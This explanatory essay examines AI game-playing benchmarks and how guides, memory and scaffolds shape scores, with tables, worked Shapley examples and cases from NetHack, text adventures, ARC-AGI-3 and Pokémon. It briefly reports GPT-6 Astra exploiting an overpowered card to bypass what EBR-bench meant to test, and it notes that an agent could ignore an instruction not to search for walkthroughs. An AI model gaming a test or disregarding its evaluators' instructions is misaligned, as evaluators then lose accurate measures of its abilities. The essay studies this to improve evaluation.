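Scores then rose sharply with GPT-6 Astra. According to a summary on Epoch AI's page for the researcher Benjamin Ou, Astra reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let a player bypass much of the fatigue management and travel planning that the benchmark was supposed to test. Earlier models had used it too, but none had worked out how to get the most from it.

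In September, Epoch AI removed the card from the game and all the reference material. It reran three other leading models and replaced their scores. In its tests, it found no significant effect of the ban on several models besides Astra. The older models' scores are from before the ban.

A reasonable argument against banning the card is that finding the strongest move in a game is a kind of learning. Epoch AI accepts that the strategy was legitimate and that its best human player had also used it. The argument for the ban is that a benchmark with one decisive trick measures only whether a model has found the trick. The perfect scores were weak evidence of learning anyway, because an agent could have spotted the card's power in its first game. The ban does make it harder to compare agents with people, who played while the card was still legal.

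A July audit of the benchmark found learning scores that were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, the leading models were improving with practice. Opus 5.5 gained five objectives when given ten playthroughs instead of two, and other leading models gained between two and three. The five-objective figure comes from one of several experimental settings, so it may somewhat overstate Opus 5.5's improvement, but the July report's title no longer describes the best models.

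### What the auditors objected to

Epoch AI had hired Generality Labs, an outside auditor, to review the original version. The auditors praised the game as "extremely well constructed" and found one software bug, since fixed. They were less satisfied with EBR-bench as a test of learning, and thought its handling of notes and memory kept models from showing what they could do.

Their central point was that an agent can carry lessons forward only through its notes and the compaction summaries. They suggested switching these off to see what each contributes. Epoch AI considered this impractical, because models go through compaction several times in a single playthrough, and offered the two-playthrough run as an approximation. That run shows whether practice helps, but not whether the lessons were carried by the notes or the summaries.

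The auditors also saw agents leave contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes in their notes. They proposed making agents reorganize their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch AI declined both because it thought a capable agent should manage its own notes and cope with compaction. It had tried giving agents more practice, as the auditors wanted, but dropped the 18-playthrough runs because they cost a lot and made little difference. It found the case for using one compaction method for every model compelling but declined, preferring to test models with the software people would normally use with them.

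Memory settings can change scores as much as learning does. Compacting the context at 250,000 tokens instead of near the model's limit raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or about 2.8 objectives, but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points. Most of the learning scores from October are no larger than these changes. Epoch AI concedes that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn.

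### Twenty games with hidden rules

Unlike EBR-bench, which gives the agent a rulebook, *Learn2Play Bench* withholds the rules, so the agent has to learn them from the results of its actions. In one of its 20 text games, the player serves dishes to a king and infers his tastes from what he refuses. In another, an innkeeper must work out which guests can't safely stay next to each other.

Ten of the games are fixed, so the agent meets the same map, recipes or puzzle every time. The other ten have new menus or guests in each episode (one complete game), but the rules stay the same.

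Agents play most games for five episodes and the five hardest for ten, in three independent trials. The researchers divide each score by a reference score for that game, usually the proven maximum, and multiply by 100. They then compute two measures of learning:

learning gain = average of the last k episodes − average of the first k episodes

score in episode t ≈ a + b × t, where the slope b is the number of points gained per episode

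Here k is 2 for a five-episode game and 3 for a ten-episode game. The hardest games count three times as much as the others in the overall averages.

| Player | Peak | Average | Learning gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | +5.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 | +4.2 |
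| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 | +1.8 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 | +7.3 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 | +2.7 |

All the models in the table used the same scaffold, OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Opus 5.5 scored highest. Qwen had the largest gain, but the top three gains are too close to rank because a model's gain varied by about four points from trial to trial.

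The human and model figures are hard to compare directly. "Best person" is a different student in each game, picked afterwards from 21 to 30 players for a high score, whereas each model's figures average three trials. The average student peaked below every agent except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode. Students also could not use code, while Opus 5 solved one game, in which players predict a machine's outputs, by writing a program to infer the formula.

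After a disappointing episode, the top three students in each fixed game set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents using Opus 5. The agents also repeated more of their previous moves. The researchers suggest that people explore more, which fits the narrow choice of decks in EBR-bench. But one of the agents had no memory of earlier episodes, so it couldn't deliberately avoid repeating its moves.

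### Raw records against written lessons

That forgetful agent is a useful control. With Kimi K3 as the model, its learning gain was +0.3, compared with +16.9 for an agent that could reread complete records of its earlier episodes. An agent cannot benefit from practice it does not remember, so the difference is good evidence that the rise comes from earlier attempts.

The researchers compared several ways of carrying experience forward. Reflexion has the model write short lessons after each episode. EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions and a helper program, ReasoningBank stores reusable lessons, and Agent Workflow Memory extracts routines from successful episodes only. These are averages over Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini:

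| What the agent keeps | Peak | Average | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 57.6 | 44.5 | +11.4 |
| Reflexion | 60.0 | 41.2 | +10.0 |
| EvoTest | 58.7 | 43.7 | +6.2 |
| ReasoningBank | 57.3 | 39.3 | +6.7 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 51.3 | 34.6 | +0.8 |
| Nothing | 52.3 | 33.0 | −1.6 |

Complete records gave the best average and the largest gain, though not the highest peak. The advantage depends on the model. With Kimi K3, complete records matched or beat every other method on every measure, but with Opus 5, EvoTest had a higher peak and average.

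A case from a gem-making game suggests why summaries can hurt. An agent using EvoTest tried to fuse jade with opal and got slag. Its rewritten instructions then banned every fusion of that kind, including combinations it had not tried, and its score stayed at 83 of 791 possible raw points. An agent with the full record could have seen that the rule was based on one failure. The researchers don't claim that this case explains the averages.

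With Kimi K3, however, keeping complete records cost about twice as much per episode as Reflexion. OpenCode, which lets the model decide when to look back at earlier results, did better than all of these methods with both Kimi K3 and Opus 5. Switching again, to the scaffold made by each model's own developer, raised Opus 5's gain from 21.3 to 27.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 14.5 to 22.2. A learning score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold.

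### Learning the rule or learning the level

To find out whether agents had learned the rules or just particular levels, the researchers also ran the games that had re-shuffled levels with the same level repeated. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when the level repeated and by 2.2 when it changed, so more than half of its improvement on the repeated level seems to have depended on the repetition. Opus 5's rate of improvement fell less, from 4.1 to 3.5. Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster when the levels changed, which is probably noise.

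Individual games show the same difference. In a game where it served a king, GPT-5 Mini chose the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three episodes, although the menu kept changing. In an office game, Opus 5 had learned to infer a new boss's preferences from the objects on their desk and scored the maximum of 137. Sonnet 5 tested each boss from scratch, ran out of actions and scored 67.

Learning a rule did not guarantee good play, either. In one run of the inn game, Opus 5 correctly stated which guests had to stay apart, but then filled the rooms so greedily that a later guest had no safe room. This knowing-doing gap involved knowledge the agent had acquired during the test.

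### Ceilings, quick learners and erratic agents

A player who starts near the maximum score cannot gain much. In a game about chemical reactions, the best student scored 100 in every episode and so gained nothing. Astra also reached 100 in all three trials, but it started lower and gained 35.5. Ranking the two by gain would put the student behind Astra, even though the student played better.

Learning quickly can also lower the gain. Suppose one agent scores 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 over five episodes, and another scores 20, 60, 60, 60 and 60. The slow learner has a slope of 10 and a gain of 30. The quick learner has a slope of 8 and a gain of only 20, because its second episode counts as part of the starting level. Plotting the whole curve would be better, or at least reporting the first score beside the gain.

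Low learning scores are also ambiguous, because the agent has to record a lesson, find it again and apply it. An agent that understood its mistake but wrote a vague note may look as if it had learned nothing. The strategy-guide test helps by supplying the notes, and its modest first result suggested that bad notes were not the only problem.

Scoring by the best of several attempts also distorts the result, because it favors erratic agents. Under EBR-bench's best-of-two rule, an agent that always scores 10 gets 10, while one that scores 5 or 15 with equal chance gets 12.5 on average. Using the rule for both the long and the short run does not remove this distortion if practice makes an agent steadier. If the erratic agent scored 12 every time after practice, its true average would have risen by 2 objectives, from 10 to 12, but its learning score would be −0.5.

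## How much does a manual or walkthrough add?

Epoch AI's strategy guide for *Earthborne Rangers* gave agents knowledge, whereas renaming and rule-change experiments take it away. If a guide raises an agent's score close to the maximum, the agent mostly lacked information, but if the score hardly changes, something else was probably limiting the agent.

guide effect = average score with the guide − average score without it

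The guide effect differs from the effect of K defined earlier. A model may already know much of what is in the guide or be unable to use it, and in either case the guide effect understates how much knowledge matters.

### Twenty-five games with and without a hint booklet

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s, including the three *Zork* games. These games describe a place in words, and the player types commands such as "go north". A person can need more than 30 hours to finish one.

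Infocom also published hint booklets called InvisiClues, with increasingly explicit hints for each puzzle. The *Zork I* booklet has three hints about a dam's control panel: the player can turn the bolt, needs the wrench to do it, and must activate the panel. A person could stop reading after the first useful hint, but the models got the whole booklet at once.

Each model played every game once with the booklet and once without it, for up to 500 commands per run. In both runs it had the text of the printed material that came in the game's box and could go back to any earlier point in the game. The guide effect therefore measures only what the booklet added.

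Phan and colleagues didn't use the games' own points, which often reward exploration more than progress through the story. They marked the essential puzzles and milestones in each game as checkpoints. A model's score for a game is the largest percentage of checkpoints it had completed at any time, and its overall score is the average over the 25 games. These are some of the 2025 results:

| Model | Without booklet | With booklet | Guide effect | Games finished with booklet |
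|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% | +33.4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | +34.1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | +37.4 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | +14.7 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | +9.8 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | +1.1 | 0 |

None of the 22 models finished any game without the hint booklet. Missing information was clearly a large part of the problem for the strongest models, but GPT-5 still failed to finish 20 of the 25 games when it had the hints.

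Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 mini scored almost the same without the booklet, but the booklet added 37 points for Gemini and only 10 for Grok. To benefit, a model has to find the right hint, connect it to its own situation and act on it. An estimate of how much information matters in these games therefore depends on which model is tested.

Giving the models more time made little difference. With 800 commands, GPT-5 scored 41.2% without the booklet and 75.1% with it, so the gap stayed at about 34 points. Some of the remaining failures came from poor memory. In *Zork I*, models misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook. In *Wishbringer*, most models that climbed a cliff could not get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had used. A hint booklet can't help with this because it doesn't record what a particular player has done.

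### What "no hints" leaves in

Infocom's games are about 40 years old and solutions to them are easy to find online, so a model that plays without the booklet may have read a full walkthrough in training. If it had memorized every solution, the booklet would add nothing to its score, even though the whole score came from prior knowledge.

Models' memory of a game seems patchy. Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, tested Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and others on *Zork I*, and notes that walkthroughs may be in their training data. When Claude entered the game's maze, it wrote in its reasoning that the maze "has a specific solution", then proposed dropping items as markers or trying directions systematically. Gerrits finds this inconsistent, but a model can know that a solution exists without remembering it, as can a person who read a walkthrough years ago. According to *TextQuests*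 (2025), Hugging Face's short summary of the benchmark, all the leading models of that year struggled in the same maze.

Gerrits also tested the effect of a manual by giving each model five runs with a minimal prompt and five with guidance from the original *Zork I* manual. The guidance covered commands, combat and the aim of the game, which is to collect treasures and put them in a trophy case. The manual made no visible difference. The models completed less than 10% of the game on average, and the best reached about 75 of 350 points.

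The manual probably helped much less than the booklets because it explains how to play but doesn't give solutions to the puzzles. Models may have known most of it already. It also doesn't address the mistakes they made. For example, ChatGPT kept returning to a mailbox it had already emptied. One weakness of the experiment is that models could see their earlier chats, so a run with the minimal prompt might have drawn on the manual from a previous run. But Gerrits saw no sign that models learned anything from earlier runs.

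A game with no published solution gives a cleaner test, and newer models can do well on one. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a homemade game on which earlier agents had seemed clueless. The game's author checked that no hints or solutions had leaked between parts of the system, then read through the run. Opus 5 formed and revised several hypotheses about a magnifying glass puzzle before finding the answer. The author would have been suspicious if it had solved the game at once.

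### NetHack advice that an agent could not fully use

In *Playing NetHack with LLMs*, Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2024) tested written advice on NetPlay, a GPT-4 Turbo agent that chooses from ready-made skills such as exploring a level. After the agent played 20 games without advice, they wrote a guide based on what had gone wrong and on strategies from AutoAscend, the hand-written bot that won the 2021 NetHack Challenge. They advised the agent to stay on the first two dungeon levels until it reached experience level 8, and to eat only monsters it had just killed.

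| Average | No guide (20 games) | Guide (10 games) | AutoAscend (100 games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack's own points | 285 | 405 | 11,342 |
| Depth reached | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Experience level | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Length of game, in turns | 1,292 | 2,627 | 21,170 |

Points varied so much from game to game that the rise from 285 to 405 could be due to chance. The doubling of survival time is better evidence that the guide helped. Depth fell because the agent followed the guide's advice to stay near the surface, so an evaluator who scored only depth would have concluded that the guide made the agent worse.

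The guided agent followed much the same strategy as AutoAscend but scored about a twenty-eighth as many points. One reason may be that it sometimes ignored information from the game. In some games it kept trying to pick up a dagger that its pet had already taken, despite messages that the dagger was gone.

Advice worked far better in short, purpose-built scenarios. In one, a boulder blocked a corridor, and the agent succeeded in one of five attempts because it usually ignored the boulder. When the instructions told it to remove any boulder in its way, it succeeded in three of five. When they also explained how to use the tools it was carrying, it succeeded every time. The two improvements show that the agent had lacked information about both what mattered and how to act.

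Detailed guidance raised the success rate from 4 of 20 to 17 of 20 across four scenarios where the agent had done badly. Scenarios chosen for bad results tend to improve somewhat by luck alone, but probably not this much. The advice in these scenarios was always about the problem at hand, whereas in a full game the agent had to work out which advice applied.

### Puzzle rules on a card

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 114 levels of six puzzle games, which an agent plays by looking at screenshots and clicking or dragging. The levels are grouped into 16 objectives, most of which require solving three to ten levels in order within an hour. In one game, Bolt Unscrew, the player frees boards by moving screws into empty holes. A player who fills the last empty hole without freeing a board can no longer solve the level, and the game gives no warning.

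An agent might fail because it doesn't know the rules or because it gets lost in the menus. To tell these apart, the researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with and without a card that stated the game's rules, and with and without a controller, a simple program that opened the game and moved on to the next level. Sol always made the puzzle moves itself. These are the average shares of levels completed:

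| | No controller | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| No rule card | 50% | 62.5% |
| Rule card | 60% | 65.4% |

The card added 10 points without the controller and 2.9 points with it, an interaction of 2.9 − 10 = −7.1 points. The card's main effect is (10 + 2.9) / 2, or about 6.5 points, and the controller's is (12.5 + 5.4) / 2, or about 9. The negative interaction would mean that the two kinds of help overlap, perhaps because both save time within the hour.

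That conclusion would be premature, because each cell has only one session per objective. In a follow-up with three GPT-5.6 models on six objectives, the card added 8.6 points without the controller and 9.6 with it, an average interaction of +1.0 point. The interaction ranged from −40 to +40 across the 18 combinations of model and objective, with a standard deviation of 19.3. The standard error of the average is therefore about 4.5 points, too large to distinguish +1.0 from zero. The controller did not help in the follow-up, and the card's modest benefit is the more reliable finding.

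The researchers also quizzed the agent about the rules five times per session, and kept its answers out of the record it used for playing. In the sessions without the controller, the card raised the share of rules that Sol stated correctly at the end from 43% to 88%, but raised completed levels only from 50% to 60%. In 16 sessions Sol could state every rule at the end, and 7 of those sessions still left levels unsolved. (The sessions without a card were not free of knowledge either. Sol stated about 14% of the rules correctly at the start and worked out more of them as it played.)

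Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents judge a move by its visible progress and overlook the options it removes. When GPT-5.6 Sol retried Bolt Unscrew levels, it made 73 moves with one hole left, and 55 of them made the level unsolvable. In 28 of those 55 cases, its stated reason included a prediction that the move would free a board. A card stating that a screw needs an empty hole does not correct that misjudgment.

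Telling the agent about its situation had a similarly narrow effect. The researchers restored 24 boards that were already lost and let Sol continue, and it got back to a playable board in 8 cases. When they told it that the board was beyond saving, it did so in 23 cases but never finished the level in the five minutes allowed.

The benchmark may understate how much the card helps, because an agent that gets stuck on one level never reaches the later ones, where the rules might have helped. The results also come from models that are no longer the strongest. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of the 16 objectives without a card.

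### Looking things up in a wiki

An agent sees a guide in its prompt without having to look for it, but with a searchable wiki it has to notice that it needs information, write a useful query, pick the right page and then act on it. For example, a NetHack agent that doesn't suspect a corpse of being rotten has no reason to look up rotten food.

Jeurissen and colleagues proposed giving NetPlay a skill for searching the NetHack wiki but did not test it, and they expected that finding the most relevant information would be tricky. NetPlay's memory held only 500 tokens and dropped the oldest messages first, so one long article could have pushed out the agent's entire record of its recent moves. Epoch AI gave every agent in EBR-bench a card database and a map of the game's locations, so its scores cannot show how much the database helped.

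To separate a failure to find information from a failure to use it, an evaluator needs a third condition, in which a person who knows the game hands the agent the right page at the right moment. These scores are invented:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No wiki | 20 |
| Wiki search | 25 |
| Right page handed over | 45 |

Search added 5 points here, although the information in the wiki was worth 25 points. The other 20 were lost because the agent failed to retrieve the right information. If the agent had also scored only 25 when given the right page, better search would not have helped, and the evaluator should look at how the agent uses what it reads. An easier check is to look in the agent's search history for whether it ever opened the relevant page before making a mistake.

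Another approach is to let a stuck agent ask for hints and count how many it needs. Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* considers this design but doubts it would work, because models in an earlier test made so little use of the hints they had.

Agents tested without a wiki also have to be kept from looking one up. *jy-crpg-bench*, a test on a long role-playing game, instructs agents not to go online for walkthroughs or code. An agent could ignore that instruction, so cutting off its internet access would be a safer control.

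### Reading the gap

| Without guide | With guide | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Near the maximum | The agent lacked information, and can use it when it has it |
| Low | Low | The agent cannot use this guide, or information was not the main obstacle |
| Middling | Higher, but well short of the maximum | The agent lacked information and something else |
| High | High | The agent did not need the guide, perhaps because it already knew the contents |
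| Any | Lower | The guide's advice conflicts with the score, or its length gets in the way |

The first row is weak evidence that the agent can plan if the guide, like Epoch AI's rewritten one, listed the steps to follow.

A complete list of moves is useful for investigating the second row, however. If an agent fails even with such a list, the cause is probably the interface or trouble keeping its place in the list, and a better strategy guide is unlikely to help. Phan and colleagues already had the material for this test, since they plotted their models' progress against an optimal walkthrough. In NetHack, an evaluator would first have to fix the seed, including the random numbers that decide each fight, and record a winning game on it.

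## How much of the score belongs to the scaffold?

Evaluators usually disclose when they give an agent a strategy guide, but a scaffold can help just as much without anyone calling it a guide. In *Pokémon Red*, one tunnel is so dark that people normally need a move called Flash to light it up. The scaffold through which Anthropic's Claude models play the game marks the tunnel's walkable squares even without Flash. A commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a forum post about these runs, noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble in the tunnel and left to get Flash. That is the standard advice, but Flash was no use to Claude because the scaffold already showed it where it could walk.

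### What the parts can replace

A perception module turns the screen into text, such as the list of coordinates that *lmgame-Bench* can supply for box-pushing puzzles. The test then no longer measures whether the model can read the picture. A memory module keeps recent moves, notes or summaries, so the model has to do less to stay coherent. Reflection adds comments on the agent's recent moves, which can replace the model's own error recovery. In *lmgame-Bench*, OpenAI's o3 writes these comments for every model, so a weaker model's score with memory switched on depends partly on o3.

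Tools let the model press buttons, look up facts or run code. A path-finding tool works out the moves to a given destination, so the model needs much less spatial planning.

Any of these parts can also contain human knowledge. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which agents raced to the first gym leader, a major opponent, in *Pokémon Emerald*. One team's scaffold included a guidebook with instructions to pick Mudkip as the first Pokémon, because Mudkip has an advantage against that opponent. Another team wrote separate instructions for each of seven phases of the route. A model could benefit from this help without knowing the game or setting its own goals.

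It is harder to divide credit between the model and the scaffold when the model writes its own tools. When GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in the PRO-LONG scaffold, it wrote a maze solver, then programs for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But the scaffold supplied only a place to run code, so most of the credit for these programs seems to belong to Astra.

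### Switching modules on and off

In 2025, *lmgame-Bench* tested 13 models on six games. Ten of the models can read images and so could play without the scaffold, which gives 60 pairs of a model and a game. According to the published averages, the model failed to beat random play in 24 of these pairs (40%) without the scaffold and in 8 (13.3%) with it.

For two games, the benchmark also reports each module separately. These are averages over three runs, in the benchmark's own points:

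| Game and model | Neither | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Sokoban, o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Sokoban, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2048, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| 2048, o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| 2048, GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

Perception helped most in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Gemini and o4-mini could evidently plan some solutions once they knew where the boxes were. GPT-4o still solved none. In 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles together, memory helped the weaker models most.

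In 2048, memory lifted GPT-4o from far below random play, which averaged 100.4, to roughly the same level. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, a companion study with the same modules, note that models without extended reasoning tend to repeat invalid moves. A random player can't get stuck that way. The memory module probably broke the repetition and did little for GPT-4o's planning.

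These models are old now, and a module that compensates for poor visual perception or repeated moves may not help a model that no longer has those problems.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose an agent's scores with two modules are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| No perception | 10 | 12 |
| Perception | 40 | 60 |

The complete scaffold adds 50 points. The add-one-in method measures each part by adding it alone to the bare agent. By this method, memory is worth 2 points and perception 30, which leaves 18 of the 50 unexplained. The leave-one-out method measures each part by removing it alone from the complete scaffold. By this method, memory is worth 20 points and perception 48, for a total of 68, which is 18 more than the scaffold adds.

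The 18 points are the interaction between the modules (60 − 40 − 12 + 10), and they appear only when both are on. Add-one-in credits them to neither module, while leave-one-out credits them in full to each. An evaluator can therefore make memory look useless or valuable by choosing between the two methods.

The Shapley value, from a branch of game theory concerned with sharing the gains of cooperation, avoids the choice. It considers every order in which someone could add the parts, records what each part adds when its turn comes, and takes the average:

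share of memory = ½ × [(12 − 10) + (60 − 40)] = 11

share of perception = ½ × [(40 − 10) + (60 − 12)] = 39

The shares sum to 50, and each module gets half of the interaction. With n parts there are 2ⁿ combinations to test, which is 32 for five parts and 1,024 for ten.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues published all four combinations for Candy Crush, a game about matching colored sweets, so the same calculation works on real scores. The figures here are rounded:

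| Model | Memory added first | Memory added last | Memory's Shapley share | Perception's Shapley share | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +61 | +214 | +137 | +220 | +358 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −84 | +30 | −27 | +266 | +239 |
| o4-mini | +92 | +455 | +273 | +103 | +377 |

Memory accounts for most of o4-mini's gain, but its contribution to Gemini's is negative. Some of this difference is noise, because each score averages only three runs and some standard deviations exceed 150 points. Even with exact measurements, though, no single figure would describe the memory module's share of the gain for all three models.

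A part's share can also be negative on average. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five parts: tools, memory, planning instructions, step-by-step reasoning and reflection. The tasks were school mathematics problems and questions that call for several facts, and most of the models were small. On the factual questions, with the smallest Llama model, tools had a Shapley share of +0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1, and planning had −0.029. Tools alone scored 0.233 over ten repetitions, compared with 0.177 for the complete scaffold.

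In every setting Liu tried, some smaller combination did at least as well as the complete scaffold. This is partly because the best of many combinations was picked afterwards, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 the differences were negligible. Still, some builders of game agents had similar experiences, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026). Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt its model, and the third-placed entrant got its best score with all the extra machinery turned off.

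Leave-one-out can undervalue parts that do the same job. If an agent has both a notepad and a searchable log, removing either one alone may not lower the score, which makes both look worthless. *SkillShapley* (2026) compared methods for ranking the parts of an agent's written instructions by deleting the parts each method ranked highest. On the three tasks it tested, performance fell fastest when the Shapley ranking determined which parts to delete.

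Shapley shares have a weakness too. They divide the gains from interactions among the components, so a component's share doesn't show how much it adds alone. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) divides the credit for training among four roles in a search agent. For one small Llama model, training the reasoning role alone added 0.1 points, yet its Shapley share was 10.3. Almost all of that share came from combinations with other trained roles. A developer who saw only the 10.3 might train the reasoning role alone and gain almost nothing.

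Leave-one-out is still the right method for deciding whether to drop a part from an existing scaffold. In the invented example, dropping memory lowers the score by 20 points, and the figure of 11 doesn't help with that decision.

### One model, two scaffolds

The two scaffolds behind GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games differ in what they keep. The Standard scaffold keeps recent turns without the model's reasoning and drops the oldest ones when space runs out, so Astra has to copy anything it wants to keep for longer into its notes. The Provider Adapter preserves the reasoning and summarizes older material. These are the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

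| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The usual comparison of 62.7% for the Standard scaffold with 99.9% for the Adapter uses each scaffold's best score, and these come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Extra reasoning mostly helped with the Standard scaffold, perhaps because it produced better notes, and made almost no difference with the Adapter. The Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting. Its 99.9% result cost about $19,000, while the Standard scaffold's 62.7% cost about $26,000.

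Game knowledge cannot explain the gap, since the same model played the same games and neither scaffold told it the rules. If Astra had learned these games in training, it would also have had little need to preserve its reasoning, because knowledge in its weights would still be available after the scaffold dropped a turn. A rule the agent worked out twenty moves ago is lost unless something stores it. This suggests that the gap comes from keeping track of what the agent has found out.

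The comparison doesn't show which change mattered, because the Adapter both preserves reasoning and replaces dropped turns with summaries. It also doesn't explain why Astra is so good at these games with both features. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% in OpenAI's test with the same two features, probably on the easier public games. Both the scaffold and the model therefore have a large effect on the score.

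Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to split the gap between the two scaffolds for another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Lencevicius ran four public games, chosen partly because the gap on them was large, and changed one thing at a time:

| Version | Old turns | Model invited to take notes | Reasoning preserved | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
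| Summaries added | Summarized | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Notes removed | Summarized | No | No | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarized | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summaries closed 86% of the 62.6-point gap, removing the invitation to take notes widened it again by 43% of its original size, and preserving the reasoning closed the remaining 57%. These percentages depend on the order in which the features were changed, as in the two-module example. Lencevicius tested only four of the eight combinations of the three features, so Shapley shares cannot be computed.

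The percentages also depend on luck because each version counts only one run per game. Two runs of the Standard scaffold on one game scored 58 and 18, and replacing one run of the third version with an earlier attempt cuts preserved reasoning's share from 57% to 35%. The safest reading is that Gemini could do much better on these games without its old reasoning, provided something else kept the information.

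In a separate experiment, Lencevicius found that dropping old turns hurts an agent when it can't recover the information they contained. The agent saw a fact early in a task and needed it after the scaffold had dropped that turn. OpenAI's small model gpt-6-luna succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it could not, about as often as if it had guessed among the ten options. With the full history, it never failed. Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 200 times when it could look the fact up and never when it could not. The age of a corpse in NetHack is a fact that an agent can't look up again. An ARC-AGI-3 agent can rediscover a forgotten rule by experimenting again, but the extra actions lower its score.

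### Pokémon, where the models know the game

In Pokémon, models have the opposite advantage, because they have read many walkthroughs. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that both Claude and Gemini recalled details of the plot and map. In its account, the first Gemini run got much further than an early Claude because Gemini remembered that the way out of one city lay behind a tree the player can cut down.

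Even with that knowledge, Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point. It needed a key lying on the floor but treated items on the floor as worthless.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished the nearly identical *Pokémon Red* a year later. Gemini's scaffold gave more help, so the order of the wins doesn't say which model was better. These are the scaffolds as they were in mid-2025, from Karten and colleagues' comparison:

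| System | What the model receives | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Screen, location, walkable squares, team statistics | Path-finder, knowledge base | Summaries in files |
| GPT Plays Pokémon | Screen, location, team statistics, money, tile colors | Buttons, a map it built itself | Goal list and notepad |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Screen, object positions, properties of each tile | Path-finding agent, code, tools it wrote itself | Notepad and map markers |
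| PokéAgent | Screen, map, team, bag | Path-finding, reflection, progress summaries | Knowledge base and recent actions |

The projects didn't even count the same things. One reported "steps", another "actions" and another "turns", without shared definitions.

Comparing one Claude with the next is also difficult, because the scaffold changed between models. For Opus 4.7, the developer added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots. Commenters on the post add that the model could now send longer sequences of button presses in one turn, which makes its step count look better. Other changes over the year had removed help, such as a second Claude that criticized the first one's play. Nobody reran the older models with the new scaffold, because a full game takes too long.

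The post attributes the win mainly to better vision. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 got stuck on puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto floor switches, and Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in. This is decent evidence that the model itself is better, since the new tool apparently didn't solve the problem. One commenter disagrees about the cause and recalls that Opus 4.6 could see the switches but dismissed them as decoration. Opus 4.7 was also lucky that none of its Pokémon could learn Dig, a move that earlier Claude models had used to leave caves, losing their progress.

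PokéAgent was designed to separate the model's influence on the score from the scaffold's. Karten and colleagues ran five models with the same scaffold on the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*, up to the first gym leader. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The average person took 1 hour 22 minutes. The game keeps running while a model thinks, so these times depend on how fast a model responds as well as how well it plays. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro even though it used more actions.

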